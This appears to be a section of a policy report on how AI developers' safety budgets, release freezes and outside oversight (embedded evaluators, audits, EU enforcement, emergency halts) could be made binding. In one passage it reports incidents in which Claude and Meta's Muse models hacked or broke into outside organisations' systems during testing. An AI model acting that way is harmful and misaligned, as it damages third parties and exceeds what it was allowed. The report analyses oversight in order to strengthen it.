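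The companies' best argument against a freeze is that it removes less risk if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. In the example, though, society still gains as long as the freeze removes at least 5% of the original risk. A developer that wants to continue has to show that freezing would remove almost none of the risk, or would increase it by putting a less careful company in the lead.

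A joint freeze would be much cheaper. Suppose $400 million of the cost of freezing alone comes from customers who switch to rivals. If every developer freezes at once, each loses only $100 million, less than the $200 million it saves. But any one of them could win the others' customers by breaking the agreement, so somebody has to check that they all comply.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of such a scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves when to pause. They could also hire a single auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests, or the law could require each developer to test and pause. Agreements between competitors may break competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

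### How a budget gives way

A company under pressure seldom has to refuse a freeze openly, because it can usually change something else.

| Way out | Earlier example | What an AI developer could do | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen the target | A software team doubles its allowance and resumes releases | Raise a capability threshold as a model approaches it | A minimum standard that the company cannot lower |
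| Redefine what counts | JPMorgan replaced its risk model during a breach | Classify an unauthorized action as a fault in the test | Outside approval of definitions |
| Grant an exception | GitLab can set repairs aside for a business goal | Let "essential" research continue during a freeze | A published reason and an end date |
| Spend what is left over | Google sees unused budget as a sign of too much caution | Release faster after a quiet quarter | No credit for unused allowance |

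Redefining failures is probably the easiest to do in good faith. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin says that Anthropic wrote to Congress attributing incidents in which its Claude model had hacked outsiders to misconfigured tests rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration when its Muse model broke into another company's systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The tests may well have been misconfigured, but a budget that counted only misaligned behavior would then have recorded no failures, even though the models had attacked real organizations.

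A company can also write two sets of rules. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" for California's law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Calvin objects that the compliance framework contains nothing binding about internal use. Companies can be fined under the law for breaking their frameworks, so they have a reason to promise less in the legal version.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is meant to block several of these ways out. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and review them periodically. Technical requirements could change, but the margin of safety could never fall below the previous level.

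### Risk compensation

Leftover budget creates a problem even if everyone follows the rules. If a new safeguard halves the risk of each release and the developer then releases twice as often, the total risk is about the same as before. DORA suspected this kind of risk compensation in software teams with good internal tools.

Most of the evidence comes from driving. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, and that this cancelled the saving in lives. A later study of Munich taxis supports part of his argument. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and observers found that drivers with the brakes took corners faster and followed other cars more closely.

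Other research contradicts him. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that seat belt use reduced traffic deaths in the United States, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive carelessly. Together, the studies suggest that people compensate for a safeguard in some settings, but that this does not generally cancel its benefit.

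Risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected, is likely to be stronger when they notice the protection and have a lot to gain from taking risks. Both are true of an AI developer in a close race. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. An error budget goes further because it specifies exactly how much more risk a team may take. This is useful when the failures are slow answers or brief outages. For severe harm, a developer could treat its limit only as a maximum, without rewarding teams for staying below it.

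### What the frameworks allow when a rival is less careful

OpenAI wrote an exception for competition into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and that its adjustment would not meaningfully add to them. It also says it would announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

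There is a reasonable argument for this. If attackers can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same help, and its refusals may hinder legitimate users. The conditions also prevent OpenAI from just copying the rival. But OpenAI decides whether they are met, and the least careful company gains influence over everyone's standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards normally let through 1% of harmful requests, and the rival's let through 20%. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards to let through 15%, they would still be stronger than the rival's. The only remaining check would be OpenAI's own estimate of the added risk, made while it was losing customers.

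Anthropic had committed to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote that policy, and it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

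A promise to pause only with a significant lead is unlikely to bind anyone when competition matters most, because the condition would rarely be met. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

Calvin lists the change as one of several signs that Anthropic is speeding up the race, along with deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these were costly. The decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but they don't oblige it to do so again.

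Much of the disagreement is about how valuable it is for a careful company to lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which rivals copy good practices because recruits and customers ask for them. He says this works best for the leading company and less powerfully for others, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. According to Calvin, Anthropic has taken a stronger position, saying that "you can't do safety from second place". If Amodei's essay is right, a careful company that pauses and falls behind loses some of its influence but not all, which weakens the case for the February change.

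Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, replies that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out. An error budget or a capability threshold is meant to settle that question beforehand by specifying what evidence would be enough.

### Reasons to expect restraint

Developers did stop in 2026, even though it set them back. OpenAI halted its most advanced training for 11 days and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. Scripps News quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" to Anthropic's internal and commercial launches. The simple calculation at the start of this section would not have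 predicted these decisions. It leaves out reputation, staff preferences, and the possibility that executives care what happens to other people.

WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but the rise may have had little to do with safety. マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell the same day, after Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had sped up the work. Investors may have bought Anthropic and sold the others because they expected Claude to help more companies replace outside software.

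A rule agreed in advance could make restraint easier, because whoever wants to continue has to argue for an exception. The rule also helps with shareholders. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before its stock market listing in November that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. Investors who bought shares after a specific warning about release freezes would have little reason to complain when one happened.

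Insurers and courts may reward such rules too. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear security research by Decker and Rauhut, which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators by how well they govern risk, not only by whether they meet the minimum requirements. Good records could reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get.

American courts can also hold a company to a higher standard than its competitors follow. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe, a tugboat had no working radio receiver, as was common at the time. The court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, a developer that refused to spend $500 million to avoid $10 billion of expected harm would look negligent, even if its rivals had not frozen either.

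A written budget would help show in a lawsuit that the company knew its limit and exceeded it, so lawyers may advise a developer to keep the budget vague or not to write one. Courts also act only after a loss and cannot collect more than the company has. Amodei wants to keep existing liability but says it is not enough by itself to ensure safety, and thezvi agrees because the incentives do not match the size of the harm.

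### Who outside the company can measure and stop

If a developer can loosen its own budget, the budget constrains it only to the extent that someone else can enforce it. An outside enforcer needs access to the records that show how much of the budget has been used, and the authority to order a halt. As of December 2026, most of the arrangements provide some access to those records but no authority to order a halt.

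| Arrangement | Can outsiders measure the spending? | Can they order a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | To a large extent at Anthropic, less clearly elsewhere | No |
| White House accord | Only through evaluators the companies engage | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Auditors can check whether a company follows its framework | The auditors cannot |
| EU AI Act | Yes, the European Commission can demand documents and test models | Yes, for models on the European market |

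The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September are meant to report incidents, help assess how a company trains its models, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Six METR employees now have offices, laptops and internal access at Anthropic roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to these publicly.

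With this access, METR could probably check an error budget if Anthropic had one. It could read incident records, see how staff had classified each event and test how many planted violations the monitoring catches. WPXI reports that METR has already used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

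Independence is harder to secure. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them and that both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than it gives METR, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's conditions for independence, which include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially.

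Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can impose penalties, while METR can only publish. Even bank examiners can miss a great deal, as the London Whale losses showed. Publication may still restrain a company if customers, staff or politicians react to it, but a company in a close race could accept the criticism and keep going.

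The White House accord of September extends the idea to more companies. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and agreed to independent evaluations. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise by withdrawing or choosing an undemanding evaluator would not be breaking the law.

Illinois's law requires outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) names it as one of three state laws that Congress should build on, and recommends yearly audits of whether a large developer has carried out its safety framework. An audit can expose an exception that a company quietly granted itself. But yearly audits are infrequent when a model can improve within weeks, and a company with a weak framework can pass by complying with it.

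The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information and test a model itself or through experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

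A fine of that size could change the decision in the worked example. With revenue of $40 billion, the developer would face a maximum fine of $1.2 billion. The developer already expects to save $200 million by freezing, so a 25% chance of the full fine would add $300 million to the expected savings and make freezing worthwhile. A California fine of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference. The EU's powers are less useful before release, because the Act largely exempts research and development on models not yet on the market. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation.

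The US government has also stopped releases without a public rule. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Somebody outside the companies can therefore in practice halt a release. However, developers cannot plan around criteria they don't know, and the public cannot tell whether officials apply them consistently.

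### Proposals for an outside halt

The companies disagree about how much of this power a government should have. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, to evaluate the most capable ones before release. CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments", and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The default is the opposite at nuclear plants, where an operator that runs out of repair time must shut the reactor down. OpenAI argues that a young agency may lack staff and equipment, and that delays would hold back useful products. But an overworked agency could let through the models that are hardest to test.

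The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI specifies the override of state laws in much more detail than the ways to measure risk, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess it. Most of these do not exist yet.

Anthropic would give the government more power. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Amodei called for an agency that could block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. In November he extended the proposal to training and internal use. However, Calvin says a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have set an enormously high bar for blocking a model and overridden significant parts of state law. In his November essay, Amodei opposes broad limits on what states can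 do.

Amodei also proposes a limit that outsiders could check without estimating any risk. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. This would give people time to notice problems they had not predicted. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If a company finished such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would take up 12% of the cycle, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up 50% to 75%. Anthropic lets staff use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, so an inspector would still have to decide which research counts as improving the next model.

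ARI wants permanent government examiners at each developer because it sees no healthy market of independent verifiers yet. If private verifiers emerge, two would examine each area of risk, and the government would eventually choose one of them so that a company could not pick only friendly ones. Under its proposal, senior officials could halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

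The court could uphold the order only if there were substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This requirement protects companies from arbitrary halts, but such evidence may be hard to produce for a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. ARI therefore expects emergency orders to be rare and would have each developer write its stopping conditions into its framework beforehand. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, work would halt until they settled the dispute.
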